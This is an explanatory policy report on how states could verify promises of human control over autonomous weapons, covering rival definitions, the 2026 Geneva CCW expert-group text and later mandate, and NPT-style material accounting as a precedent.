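# Verifying human control over military AI when states reject a shared definition

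## What human control means and what it takes to check it

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Simple kinds, such as landmines and ships' guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, are old. Better sensors and software now let armed forces build such weapons for attack as well as defence, and many governments have promised to keep them under human control. In the broadest sense, human control is the human judgement and action that direct and limit a use of force, but governments disagree about what else it requires.

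Suppose two rival states promise to keep military AI under human control. The first means that an officer must judge every attack before it happens. The second means that an officer decided to launch the weapon and can call it back. Each wants to know whether the other is keeping its word, since a state that holds back alone may put itself at a disadvantage. When the first state examines its rival's weapons, it concludes that the rival has broken the promise, while the rival believes it has kept it. Better intelligence would not settle the disagreement, because both may have the facts right and differ only over what the promise means.

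Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps a commitment. It is easiest when everyone interprets the commitment the same way. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), who decide by consensus, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade and still interpret "control" in several ways.

### Four accounts of control

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for public scrutiny of weapons, coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". In a 2016 paper, its managing partner, Richard Moyes, derived the phrase from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a fire button because a computer prompted it, without really understanding the situation, is not exercising control in any substantive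 sense. The word "meaningful" therefore requires substantial human control without specifying how much is enough.

The more definite part of the phrase is "individual attacks". Under international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, a commander must legally judge for each attack whether the target is military, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and what precautions are possible. Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, concluded that a weapon must not go from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to and judges the new attack separately. They also wrote that control is stronger when the technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, the user has accurate information, humans act in time and have a chance to intervene, and there is accountability afterwards. They left open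 how much of each is enough and expected the answer to be political.

The United States instead prefers the term "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs these weapons in the American forces, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise those levels of judgment. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the CCW talks, explained the same wording from an earlier edition of the directive. "Appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right level can differ by weapon, type of warfare and even function within one weapon. Less human involvement is sometimes better, as when a ship's defences must hit an incoming missile faster than any gunner could.

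The American paper also separates judgement from control. An operator could control every aspect of a weapon yet exercise hardly any judgement, if he only pressed a button by reflex to approve whatever it recommended. Article 36 worried about the same kind of operator and concluded that control must be meaningful. The United States concludes instead that control is the wrong thing to ask about, and that what matters is whether force carries out the commander's intention.

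The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose mandate includes promoting international humanitarian law (IHL), focuses on control over a weapon's effects. As the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains, the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the particular object it will strike, or the exact time and place. When activating the weapon, the user therefore has to judge that every possible strike will be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. This is possible only if tight limits keep the number of possible outcomes small. A user who cannot understand, predict or explain what the system will do has no control over its effects.

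That much is the ICRC's reading of existing law. It also wants a new treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. Other autonomous weapons could be used only against targets that are military by nature, such as warships and military radars, and only where no civilians are present. Their use would be limited in area, duration and scale, and a human supervisor would have to be able to step in.

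China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) works from the other end and describes what a weapon beyond control would look like. An unacceptable weapon has five features:

- it carries a sufficient lethal charge;
- no human intervenes in or controls it during the entire task;
- nobody can terminate it once it has started;
- it kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
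- it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

China suggested a ban on weapons with all five features. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, which covers the talks for a disarmament group, noted that treating the features as a package set China's proposal apart from some others. Requiring all five makes the ban very narrow. Armed forces would probably not want a weapon that they could not stop and that killed whatever it met, so they would lose little by giving such weapons up. China considers a highly autonomous weapon acceptable if it complies with IHL, stays under human control and can be suspended by humans at any time.

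The five features predate 2022. In *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) collected twelve official definitions and found the same list in a Chinese text from 2018, which used it to define lethal autonomous weapons as a whole. They also quote a much broader definition used by the People's Liberation Army in 2011, which covered weapons that use AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically.

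### One radar-hunting munition under all four

A loitering munition is a drone that carries a warhead, circles over an area until it finds a target, and then dives into it. Imagine that an officer sends one into an area ten kilometres square around an enemy air-defence site on an empty stretch of coast. It will fly for an hour, and its software responds only to the emissions of one model of military radar. The officer doesn't know which radar will be switched on, if any, but can see the munition's status and recall it until the last few seconds before impact.

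By the Department of Defense's own glossary this is an autonomous weapon, because a type of target, such as a particular model of tank or aircraft, does not count as a target that the operator has selected. Had the officer picked out one particular group of radars, the same munition would be semi-autonomous. It could still meet the American standard comfortably. The paper of 2018 gives geographic boundaries and sensors tuned to distinctive military signals as examples of sensible use, and cites an existing anti-radar missile as a case of autonomy that increased control over force. The human judgement lies in the decision to launch with those settings. (A new weapon of this kind would still need approval from senior Pentagon officials.)

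The ICRC would probably accept this mission as well, but for a different reason. A military radar is a military objective by nature, so if it is a lawful target at launch, it will almost certainly still be one an hour later. A civilian truck that soldiers have borrowed, by contrast, is a lawful target only while they are using it. The recall button matters less here because the legal assessment has to hold at activation, and supervision is an addition to that assessment.

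The case is harder to decide under Article 36's standard. Moyes argued that the law requires human judgement about a specific military objective at a specific time, and the officer never picked out a radar. But he also accepted that one attack can include several objects if it is limited in space and time. If an hour over a small military site counts as one attack, then the officer has judged it. A slightly larger area or longer period could easily lead to the opposite conclusion.

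Under China's definition, the recall button is almost enough to settle the question. The munition has only the first of the five features, a lethal charge.

So the answer under all four texts is yes or probably yes. But as the table shows, small changes to the mission lead to different answers under different texts. The table applies the texts to hypothetical cases, and none of the four bodies has ruled on these cases.

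| Change to the mission | Article 36 | United States | ICRC | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The box grows to a whole province and the flight to twelve hours | Probably fails: more area and time mean less control | Can pass, if the commander intends it and the weapon performs as expected | Probably fails: the user cannot foresee every possible strike | Can pass while recall works |
| Jamming cuts the recall link | Doubtful, and more so the longer the flight | Can pass: judgement came at launch | Fails the proposed treaty limits unless the munition disables itself | Not acceptable, but not in the banned class |
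| Families live around the radar site | Depends on what the officer knew about them | Depends on the officer's legal judgement at launch | Fails the proposed treaty limits | Depends on compliance with IHL |

The verdicts differ because each standard bases control on something different: Article 36 on a judgement about each attack, the United States on a commander's intention, the ICRC on foreseeable effects, and China mainly on a way to stop the weapon. In the jamming case, China's paper classes the munition as neither acceptable nor unacceptable. Nobody can recall the munition, so it no longer fits the description of an acceptable weapon, but it still picks out radars and does not learn, so it lacks at least two of the five features of an unacceptable one.

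### The steps of a check

A promise about human control needs a rule, something observable, a way to measure it, a judgment of the result, and a response, and it can fail at any of these points. Most declarations contain only the rule. A narrower rule than "human control" would be that the operator can recall the munition until ten seconds before impact. An inspector could observe the recall command and what the munition does next, perhaps over forty test flights, some of them under jamming. If the recall works in thirty-eight of the flights, somebody has to judge whether that is a breach, a fault, or good enough. The response might be a private question, a demand for repairs, a public accusation, or a decision by the other side to stop complying too.

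Measurement goes wrong in two ways. A miss is a breach that the check fails to catch, and a false alarm is a flag on conduct that kept the rule. Suppose inspectors review the records of 1,000 strikes, 50 of which broke a rule. Their test catches 80 per cent of breaches and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. They find 40 breaches and miss 10, which sounds respectable. But they also flag 95 of the 950 proper strikes, so of their 135 accusations only 40 are true. A stricter test might wrongly flag only 4 per cent of proper strikes and catch 60 per cent of breaches. The false alarms drop to 38 and the misses double to 20. (These numbers are invented; the trade-off is general.)

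The trade-off is severe for human control because the available signs are so indirect. For example, a rule could flag every strike that an operator approved in under ten seconds. It would catch some operators who approve strikes without thinking, but it would also flag an officer who had studied the target all morning and miss a bored one who waited half a minute before approving.

Two inspectors with a complete and accurate account of the jammed munition's flight could still disagree on whether anyone broke a promise if they define human control differently. A better test would not settle this disagreement, because it is neither a miss nor a false alarm.

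### Why control is harder to observe than a missile

Human control is a relation between people and software, and most of it cannot be seen from the outside. This makes it harder to verify than missiles, which inspectors can count, measure and photograph, and whose dimensions do not change from day to day.

*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), distinguishes control over the weapon's parameters, over the environment of use, and through human–machine interaction during use. An inspector in a hangar could read the parameters if the owner allowed it. The other two kinds of control exist only while someone is using the weapon, usually in secret during a war. Even then, there is only indirect evidence of whether the person at the console was thinking, which is what both Article 36 and the United States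 care about most.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) separate two questions: how to secure a proper quality of human involvement through training and design, and which decisions to reserve exclusively for human operators. They considered the reserved decisions more crucial. These are probably also easier to check, because software can be designed to block firing without a human command, and testers can confirm that it does, but they can't test an operator's attention in the same way.

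But the test holds only for the version of the software that the inspector saw. Before fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, the Department of Defense requires proof that engineers can reprogram it quickly to correct unintended behaviour. This sensible safety rule also means that an owner could change the targets, the boundaries or the need for human approval soon after the inspector left, without any visible change to the weapon. Some weapons may already be able to attack without human approval. Researchers writing for the ICRC's blog (2023) found that most makers of loitering munitions say a human operator controls the release of force, but some also hint that their products could attack without one.

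States already have one procedure for examining new weapons, the legal review, in which a state assesses whether it can use a new weapon lawfully. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to carry out these reviews under Article 36, from which the campaign group takes its name. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its policy requires these reviews, including for modifications to weapons. Legal reviews are limited as a check for outsiders because the state examines itself and need not publish the result.

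The campaign group Article 36 also argues that autonomous weapons could loosen the legal tests used to review them. Those tests are built around the idea of an attack, and they become less strict if autonomous weapons lead lawyers to treat ever larger operations as one attack. The ICRC adds that opaque software may prevent reviewers from understanding what a weapon will do.

### Three routes to a check

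The obvious remedy is a shared definition of the required control that all parties accept as the standard for judging them. Taddeo and Blanchard argue that without a common understanding of autonomous weapons, it is hard to identify what to ban, let alone enforce a ban. Some lawyers hoped that control would be easier to agree on than autonomy. *Filling the Empty Box*, published by the European Society of International Law, presents human control as a way to avoid the dispute over where automation ends and autonomy begins. In practice, much of the dispute became about what human control means.

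China says a definition is the key to any practical measure, and proposes a very narrow one. The United States thinks that new standards for human–machine interaction would soon be obsolete, and that "human control" is open to different interpretations. The objection about obsolescence seems fair for rules about screens and interfaces. It is weaker against a rule limiting every mission to a set area and time, since the Pentagon already requires its weapons to stay within the area and time their commanders intend.

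A second possibility is to hold each state to its declared standard, its own published description of the control it requires. States would not have to agree on a definition, but a state could declare a vague standard. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had missed an opportunity to clear up ambiguities when it reissued its directive. CNAS (2023), an American think tank, noted that the phrase about appropriate levels of judgement, a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations, had not changed. An outsider would struggle to prove that a level of judgement was inappropriate. Other parts of the directive are easier to check, such as the requirement for clear procedures to switch functions on and off.

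A state can also define autonomy so narrowly that its declared standard constrains almost nothing. Britain for a time defined an autonomous system as one that understands "higher-level intent", which no existing machine did, according to Taddeo and Blanchard. Britain's statement that it had no plans to acquire such weapons therefore left it free to build nearly anything. China's working paper lets each country choose its own measures for acceptable weapons, and proposes workshops and exchanges of practice but no duty to publish.

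The remaining option is for the parties to leave human control undefined and agree on something measurable to check instead. For the radar munition, candidates include its area, flight time, target signature and recall function. The ability to stop a weapon looks the most promising, because some form of it appears in all four accounts, though with very different weight. In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC allowed that a treaty could be based on the principle of human control without listing "human control" as an explicit requirement, and most of the limits it proposes are closer to being measurable.

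An agreed observable cannot guarantee the human control it stands in for. A recall function might pass every test even when no operator is present to use it. States that choose this route would have to accept that they are checking only the recall function, and decide whether that is worth doing on its own.

Whatever the route, four questions bring out how much a promise of human control is worth to anyone other than the state that made it:

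1. **What was promised?** "The operator can recall the munition" and "a human judges each attack" are different promises, and a state may make the first while its audience hears the second.
2. **What can be observed?** This covers the weapon, its settings, its records and the conduct of the people who use it, and also whether any of that stays the same after the check.
3. **Who checks?** It may be the force that fired the weapon, another part of the same government, a rival state, an international body, or a journalist with photographs of the wreckage. They differ in what they can see and in what they stand to gain from the answer.
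4. **What happens when readings differ?** If jamming cuts the link and the munition strikes anyway, one state may call it a breach and the other an accident of war. A treaty can send the dispute to a commission or to a meeting of the parties. Where it provides nothing, each state acts on its own reading.

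## The 2026 Geneva text on autonomous weapons

The longest attempt at a shared definition is the one under the CCW. On Friday 4 September 2026, the convention's Group of Governmental Experts, in which delegates of the member states draft proposals, adopted its final report by consensus. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text "defining" the weapons. That is roughly right, since states agreed on a working characterisation of them. They also agreed that "control and human judgement" are needed when armed forces use the weapons, but not on what the control must consist of.

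According to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2025), the group's mandate was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Delegates were to write the parts of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. They met for thirty days over three years and worked from a single draft, which the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. UNODA (2026) lists the versions, including drafts dated 18 December 2025, 5 June and 7 July 2026, a revision dated 3 September, and the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

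Two sets of United Nations transcripts cover the end of the process. *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) covers the last drafting week, and *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* covers the 8 September meeting at which the chair presented the result. Speech-recognition software produced these transcripts, partly from interpreters' English, so their exact wording is less certain than that of the drafts.

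### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), describes such a system as a combination of arms and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system still fits this description if an operator has set the parameters of its targets, or if it damages objects without killing anyone.

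By the last week this had become paragraph 25, and delegates were arguing over single words. The chair suggested describing components that operate together "to" identify, select and engage a target. Britain wanted to restore "can", and Germany, Norway, Japan and Canada agreed, according to the United Nations transcript of 1 September. Israel preferred "to" because it ties the components more clearly to the functions that characterise the system.

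The choice between "to" and "can" matters for verification. "To" points to a weapon's purpose, for which the best evidence is usually the maker's word, while "can" points to what the weapon does, which an outsider can test. The group settled on "is capable of", and on 4 September the chair read an understanding of the phrase into the record. According to the United Nations transcript, the phrase governs everything after it in the paragraph, and neither the purpose of the design nor the weapon's primary function matters. Delegations had proposed wording based on purpose and function, but the group had not adopted it.

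Suppose a company sells a loitering munition as always needing an operator's approval, but its software also contains a hidden mode that attacks without approval. A test of purpose would count the sales brochure as evidence that the munition is not an autonomous weapon, while a test of capability would classify it as one as soon as an inspector found the mode. Verification is harder when the owner denies that such a mode exists, because the inspector then has to prove that the software doesn't contain one.

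Paragraph 25 also excludes a system from the characterisation when the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined a specific target or a specific group of targets. The chair understands a group to mean something like a particular formation that those people have identified, not a class of targets within which the system finds its own. In examples Norway offered during the week, a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a known road is one group, but three known combatants in different parts of the battlefield are not. On this reading, as under the Pentagon's glossary, the radar-hunting munition described earlier is an autonomous weapon.

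Delegations also disagreed about timing. The chair's suggestion would have excluded a weapon only if people had determined the moment of engagement as well as the target. China objected that weapons which wait passively for a target have existed since the First World War, that their operators can never know the moment of engagement, and that the change would cover many weapons that are not autonomous. The United States proposed "timing of attack" and Britain proposed "circumstances of engagement". Singapore replied to Britain that a commander can only anticipate circumstances, since the weather and the enemy also affect them. The understanding that the chair later read out depends on who determined the targets and does not mention timing.

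China's acceptance of this paragraph is a bigger change than it may seem, because the characterisation is far broader than the five-feature description in China's 2022 working paper. It also covers weapons that people can stop and that do not learn. But China has agreed only on what to call these weapons, and it can still argue that a ban should cover very few of them. Türkiye stated for the record that it regards the paragraph as descriptive and without prejudice to later understandings, as one of the paragraph's own sub-paragraphs provides.

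### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement"

The December draft of the GGE on LAWS required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States "should" ensure it through measures that included a responsible chain of command; limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements; and a way to deactivate the weapon in time. The table follows the main provisions from that draft onward. Its last column is based on what the chair and delegations said about the report when they adopted and presented it.

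| Subject | December 2025 draft | Drafts of June to early September 2026 | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon | "Can" identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention | Same core, with disputes over "can", "lethal force" and the moment of engagement | "Is capable of" doing so, whatever its purpose |
| The human element | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | July: "human judgement and control", not necessarily constant or direct. The chair then suggests "control and human judgement" | "Control and human judgement", which people exercise directly or indirectly |
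| Measures of control | States "should" ensure them | Dispute over whether they are duties or examples | A basic list, without detailed guidance |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability | Absent | Present in June | Absent |
| Legal review after modification | Present | Present in June | Absent |
| Limits on making and transferring unlawful weapons | Present | Chair removes them on 3 September | Absent |

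The paragraph numbers also changed, so the statements are easy to misread. The paragraph on the human element was 36 in July and 35 on 3 September, after the chair removed the old paragraph 34. The list of measures moved from paragraph 38 to 37, and by the next afternoon Türkiye was citing an item from that list as 36(d).

The change in word order affects what the adjective "human" covers. It applies to both nouns in "human judgement and control", but only to judgement in "control and human judgement", so the second wording doesn't require the control to be human.

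Israel had objected to the older phrase for some time. According to the United Nations transcript of the drafting week, its delegate argued that coupling the two words strongly suggests that a human must keep controlling the system while it operates. Israel holds that people can exercise judgement earlier, when they design the system, set its operating limits, plan the mission and decide to activate it. Britain supported the new order for a different reason. It argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that keep an attack lawful, and that the judgement those controls put into effect must stay human.

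Singapore thought the edits were moving in the right direction. Canada preferred the old phrase but could accept the new one if the paragraph kept a role for humans in deciding how much control an attack needs. The ICRC didn't insist on either order. It repeated its view that the law requires control over a weapon's effects, and said this does not necessarily mean direct control over the weapon.

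Norway was very sceptical and saw the older phrase as a safeguard against handing ever more tasks to machines. Pakistan feared that "control" without "human" would suggest that a machine could control itself. It pointed out that people draw the boundary, limit the duration and keep the ability to switch the weapon off.

A software boundary can stop a munition from leaving a ten-kilometre box. Britain could call this a control that isn't human, since no person acts when the munition turns back, while Pakistan could call it a human control, since a person drew the box. An inspector could test the boundary without deciding which description is right. The argument over word order therefore probably matters less for verification than the delegates' effort suggests.

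A more important clause in the same paragraph was the chair's suggestion that humans exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects that the attack will comply with the law. Pakistan objected that this determination could become a substitute for control. A state could meet the requirement by deciding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if it could not restrain the weapon afterwards. Norway added that the duty of constant care in Additional Protocol I sometimes requires a commander to reassess when circumstances change. Both countries preferred Ireland's proposal, which would also require humans to remain able to give effect to their judgement while the system operates.

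The radar munition shows the difference between the two versions. It might fly for twelve hours with no radio link, and in the fourth hour a column of refugees might camp beside the radar. The officer has done everything required if a determination at launch is enough, but the force has fallen short if it must keep a capacity to act, because nobody could have called the munition off. Testers can also try out a capacity to act, whereas the evidence of a determination is a document at best, and perhaps only the officer's word.

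Israel, by contrast, objected to the clause because even "provided they determine" might require a human determination for each use. When delegations described the adopted text on 8 September, they mentioned direct or indirect human control, but none mentioned a capacity to act on the judgement during the operation.

### The case against a common standard

Russia accepts that human control is important. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate told the meeting on 8 September that control over these weapons helps ensure compliance with international humanitarian law, and that states should decide the specific forms and methods of control themselves. Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions, and believes the weapons can reduce harm in war.

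The legal argument for this position is serious. International humanitarian law already applies to every weapon, and it mostly judges what an attack does. Israel wanted the text to focus on whether the outcome is lawful and leave the decision-making process to each state. If the text prescribed a process, a force whose weapons hit only warships could be in breach because its operators followed the wrong procedure, while a careless force could comply by following the approved one.

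The ICRC replied that control over effects is not a new rule, because existing law already requires it. Austria replied that if every state interprets the law for itself, the different readings may undermine it. Austria's point is more practical and more directly relevant to verification. Two states can both accept that IHL applies and still have nothing to check in each other's arsenals before a war, because a rule about outcomes gives an inspector little to examine until an attack has happened.

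In the United Nations transcript of the drafting week, Singapore gave the best practical example against continuous control. An air-defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming threat, and a human probably could not intervene meaningfully in that time. Singapore therefore considered it impossible to carry out Ireland's proposal that humans keep the capacity to act throughout the operation. Norway answered that the proposal did not require constant control, only that somebody be able to apply the result of a legal judgement to the system at the point when the law requires that judgement.

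The example is a decisive objection to a rule requiring constant supervision, but by September neither Norway nor Pakistan was asking for one, and the July draft already contained a statement that constant direct control was not necessarily required. The example is a much weaker objection to a duty to limit the hours and the sector in which the guns fire automatically, or to let the crew switch them off.

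Israel's worry about how others would read the phrase is harder to dismiss, because diplomats and campaigners tend to quote short phrases without the qualifications that follow. Norway would have preferred to build a common understanding of what "human judgement and control" means and doesn't mean. That would have met the objection, but it would also have created the shared definition that the objecting states were trying to avoid.

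The American position is less clear from the record. Pakistan recalled an American proposal that humans give effect to their judgement through direct or indirect control, including measures they take before using the weapon. Israel said the United States and South Korea were among those who shared its view that the listed measures were tools for particular circumstances, not requirements. Israel, rather than the United States, explicitly objected to treating judgement and control as a single concept. After the adoption, the United States praised the paragraphs for explaining how the two concepts relate, which fits its long-standing preference for keeping them separate.

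The ICRC opposed turning the measures into options. It called them a minimum baseline and noted that they set no maximum area or duration, and that two of them required only that a user be able to do something, not that the user do it. Canada disagreed and did not consider the measures to be existing or cumulative obligations. Pakistan suggested leaving the wording between these positions, arguing that if states could not make the list mandatory, they should at least not make it optional. That may have helped states agree on a text, but it is hard to accuse a state of a breach when it is unclear whether the list is binding.

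The objection most directly about verification concerns secrecy. On 4 September, according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye put on record its understanding that the report should not be read as requiring states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data. Türkiye also recorded that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control in every phase of use.

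A state has good reason to protect this material, because an enemy who knows how a weapon recognises a radar can probably build a decoy for it. But testers can check a boundary or a recall command without source code. It would be harder to show that a munition never changes its own targets, since no number of flights covers every situation. To show this, they would need access to the software, or a good reason to trust somebody who has it.

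### What negotiators deleted

Brazil complained on 8 September that references to predictability, reliability and traceability had been in all previous versions of the text, but the December draft contains none of the three words. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, argued in comments on the draft that adequately understanding a weapon's effects depends on these qualities. Ireland recalled that the draft of 5 June 2026 had included recognition of the need for them.

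The words on reliability seem to have disappeared in the last day and a half of the talks. On 3 September, Armenia still welcomed the revised draft's safeguards on reliability, according to the United Nations transcript. The chair explained that some delegations did not regard terms in one paragraph, probably the one with these words, as agreed under international humanitarian law, and that he had added clarifications to keep the paragraph. Austria later blamed a few unnamed delegations for last-minute changes.

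The objection to the terms has some force, since "reliable" without a failure rate is nearly as loose as "appropriate". But each deletion also takes something away from a future inspector. Drawing on the lists that Brazil, Cuba, Ireland and Norway gave in the United Nations transcript of 8 September, the main losses are these:

- Predictability would have given an inspector grounds to ask the owner for a forecast of the weapon's behaviour, and to compare it with what happened in tests.
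- Reliability concerns how often the weapon works as intended. If a recall command fails in two of forty flights, the inspector now has no agreed principle under which to object, let alone an agreed number.
- Explainability means that people can find out why a system chose a target. After a wrong strike, this helps to separate a bad order from bad software.
- Traceability means that investigators can reconstruct the steps and decisions behind an attack. This is probably the most serious loss, because someone who arrives after a strike has little to work with except records and wreckage.
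- Human authorisation of material changes to the mission or its targets would have meant that the settings in force at launch still applied at impact, unless a person had changed them.
- Legal review after modification would have made a state examine the weapon again after a major software update. Without it, a review may describe a version that no longer exists.

Türkiye was still interpreting the item on mission parameters on the afternoon of 4 September, so negotiators probably removed or weakened it in the final hours. The United States and France named reviews of modified systems as an issue left for the next round, which suggests that they could return.

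The chair had already removed the old paragraph 34 on 3 September. Some delegations could not accept the word "shall" in it because it sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. According to Austria, the paragraph dealt with manufacturing, among other things. The equivalent passage in the December draft would have had states refrain from making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that they could not use lawfully. States could have kept a minimum number for training and countermeasures, but would have had to destroy them afterwards. This provision resembled traditional arms control more than any other in the draft, because inspectors know how to count stocks and watch weapons being destroyed.

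None of these delegations listed human review of AI-generated targets among the losses, and the December draft contains no separate rule requiring it. Paragraph 25 mostly does not cover software that only proposes targets for a person to approve, because a human intervenes before the attack.

Some provisions that an inspector could use probably survived. Nobody complained that the text had lost the limits on area and duration or the ability to deactivate a weapon, and Norway acknowledged that the report contains some basic measures for retaining control. But the ICRC regretted that the report does not turn its findings into specific operational guidance, and Panama regretted the lack of guidance on how to apply judgement and control in practice.

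### No duty to show anyone anything

The December draft of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems does not require states to submit to outside verification or report to other states. States "must" have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of the law. The draft also encourages states to share their legal review practices voluntarily, with allowance for national security and commercial secrets.

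The final report appears to be no stronger on verification. France's delegate listed "verification measures" among its contents, according to the United Nations transcript, but the transcript was machine-generated from an interpreter's English, and no other delegation mentioned such measures. The chair's summary covers the characterisation, the law, the human element, ways to reduce risk, and accountability. Outside inspection was apparently never close to being in the text, since even the states and organisations that regretted missing provisions did not complain of its absence.

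The report isn't binding either. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations, and that the word "must" refers only to duties a state already has. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, so in its view the text doesn't bind it to the protocol's duty to review new weapons.

Two suggestions for the next round would go a little further. India asked for a forum where states discuss how they implement the agreed elements at home. The United States proposed voluntary exchanges on how states carry out their IHL obligations, which it described as a confidence-building and transparency measure. Either could lead states to publish declared standards. Russia's position would also permit this, since a state that chooses its own forms of control can describe them. However, a state that wants to conceal its practices can decline to take part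 in a voluntary scheme.

### The mandate to 2028

The expert group left the next step to the Seventh Review Conference of the CCW, which met in Geneva for five days in November 2026. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that before the conference opened, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument, and that around 100 countries supported binding rules.

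Other counts of support measure slightly different things. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, that were ready to negotiate from the group's text. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for an instrument, according to an ICRC statement in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). None of these majorities could decide the matter in Geneva, because the CCW works by consensus.

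The conference agreed on a weaker mandate early on Saturday 21 November. Anews reports that a group of governmental experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The conference's president said the parties settled on "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity.

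Press accounts differ on which states opposed binding rules. Yeni Şafak, citing a Swiss broadcaster, names the United States and Russia, and Khaama Press adds Israel. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) attributes the charge against Russia and the United States to treaty advocates.

The states' statements in September are a better guide, although positions may have changed by November. Russia wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. Türkiye went further, saying the group's work should not even be a step towards a binding instrument. In the United Nations transcript of 8 September, the United States did not rule one out. It asked for a mandate of several years, whatever its wording, with more sessions and subgroups on legal and technical questions. Israel was ready to continue discussions under any mandate the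 parties agreed on, and India wanted more time to deliberate. China asked only for a mandate acceptable to all.

Singapore made the most careful case for delay. It argued that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons refused to join, so a premature treaty would not be the gold standard its supporters want. New Zealand and Norway thought that enough groundwork existed and that the remaining disputes could be resolved during treaty negotiations. Singapore is probably right that a treaty would do little to restrain the states that stayed out. But waiting for those states lets them control the timetable, and the text they have agreed to after more than ten years of talks does not require them to show anything to anyone.

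The November conference was also an opportunity to review how the parties implement the existing convention, but according to Nakamitsu, procedural disagreements prevented this.

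## Arms treaties checked without an agreed definition

Several older arms treaties left a central term without an agreed definition, or limited something outsiders could not see, and governments still verified compliance. This suggests that the lack of a shared definition only partly explains the lack of verification in the Geneva text.

### Counting material instead of weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 forbids all but five of its parties from acquiring nuclear weapons, but it does not define "nuclear weapon". Its first article, reproduced in the Nautilus Institute's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (2026), refers to "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices".

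A year before the NPT, Latin American governments had already defined a nuclear weapon in a treaty of their own, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). The definition covers any device that can release nuclear energy "in an uncontrolled manner" and has characteristics suited to war. It is a good definition but of little use to an inspector, because by the time anyone finds a finished device, the treaty has already failed. For verification, the Latin American treaty relies on the same inspectors as the NPT, who look for something other than finished devices.

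Those inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and what they account for is material. Every nuclear weapon contains plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to produce. The operator of a nuclear plant records all the material that enters and leaves, and periodically measures what is there. Inspectors then check the records by counting items, weighing them and taking samples, and they leave seals and cameras behind between visits. The central calculation is simple:

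*opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for*

Say a plant starts the year with 120 kilograms of plutonium, receives 60 and ships 55. The books show 125, but the stocktaking finds 123.5, so 1.5 kilograms are unaccounted for. If the plant's measurements are normally good to within half a kilogram, somebody has some explaining to do. If they are good only to within two kilograms, the difference may be nothing more than measurement error or residue in the pipes. (The figures are invented.)

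Inspectors also need to know how much missing material matters. The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount with which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (Moore, 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). These amounts allow for losses in manufacturing, so they are larger than the minimum needed for an explosion. The IAEA schedules its inspections so that a state should not be able to divert a significant quantity between two visits.

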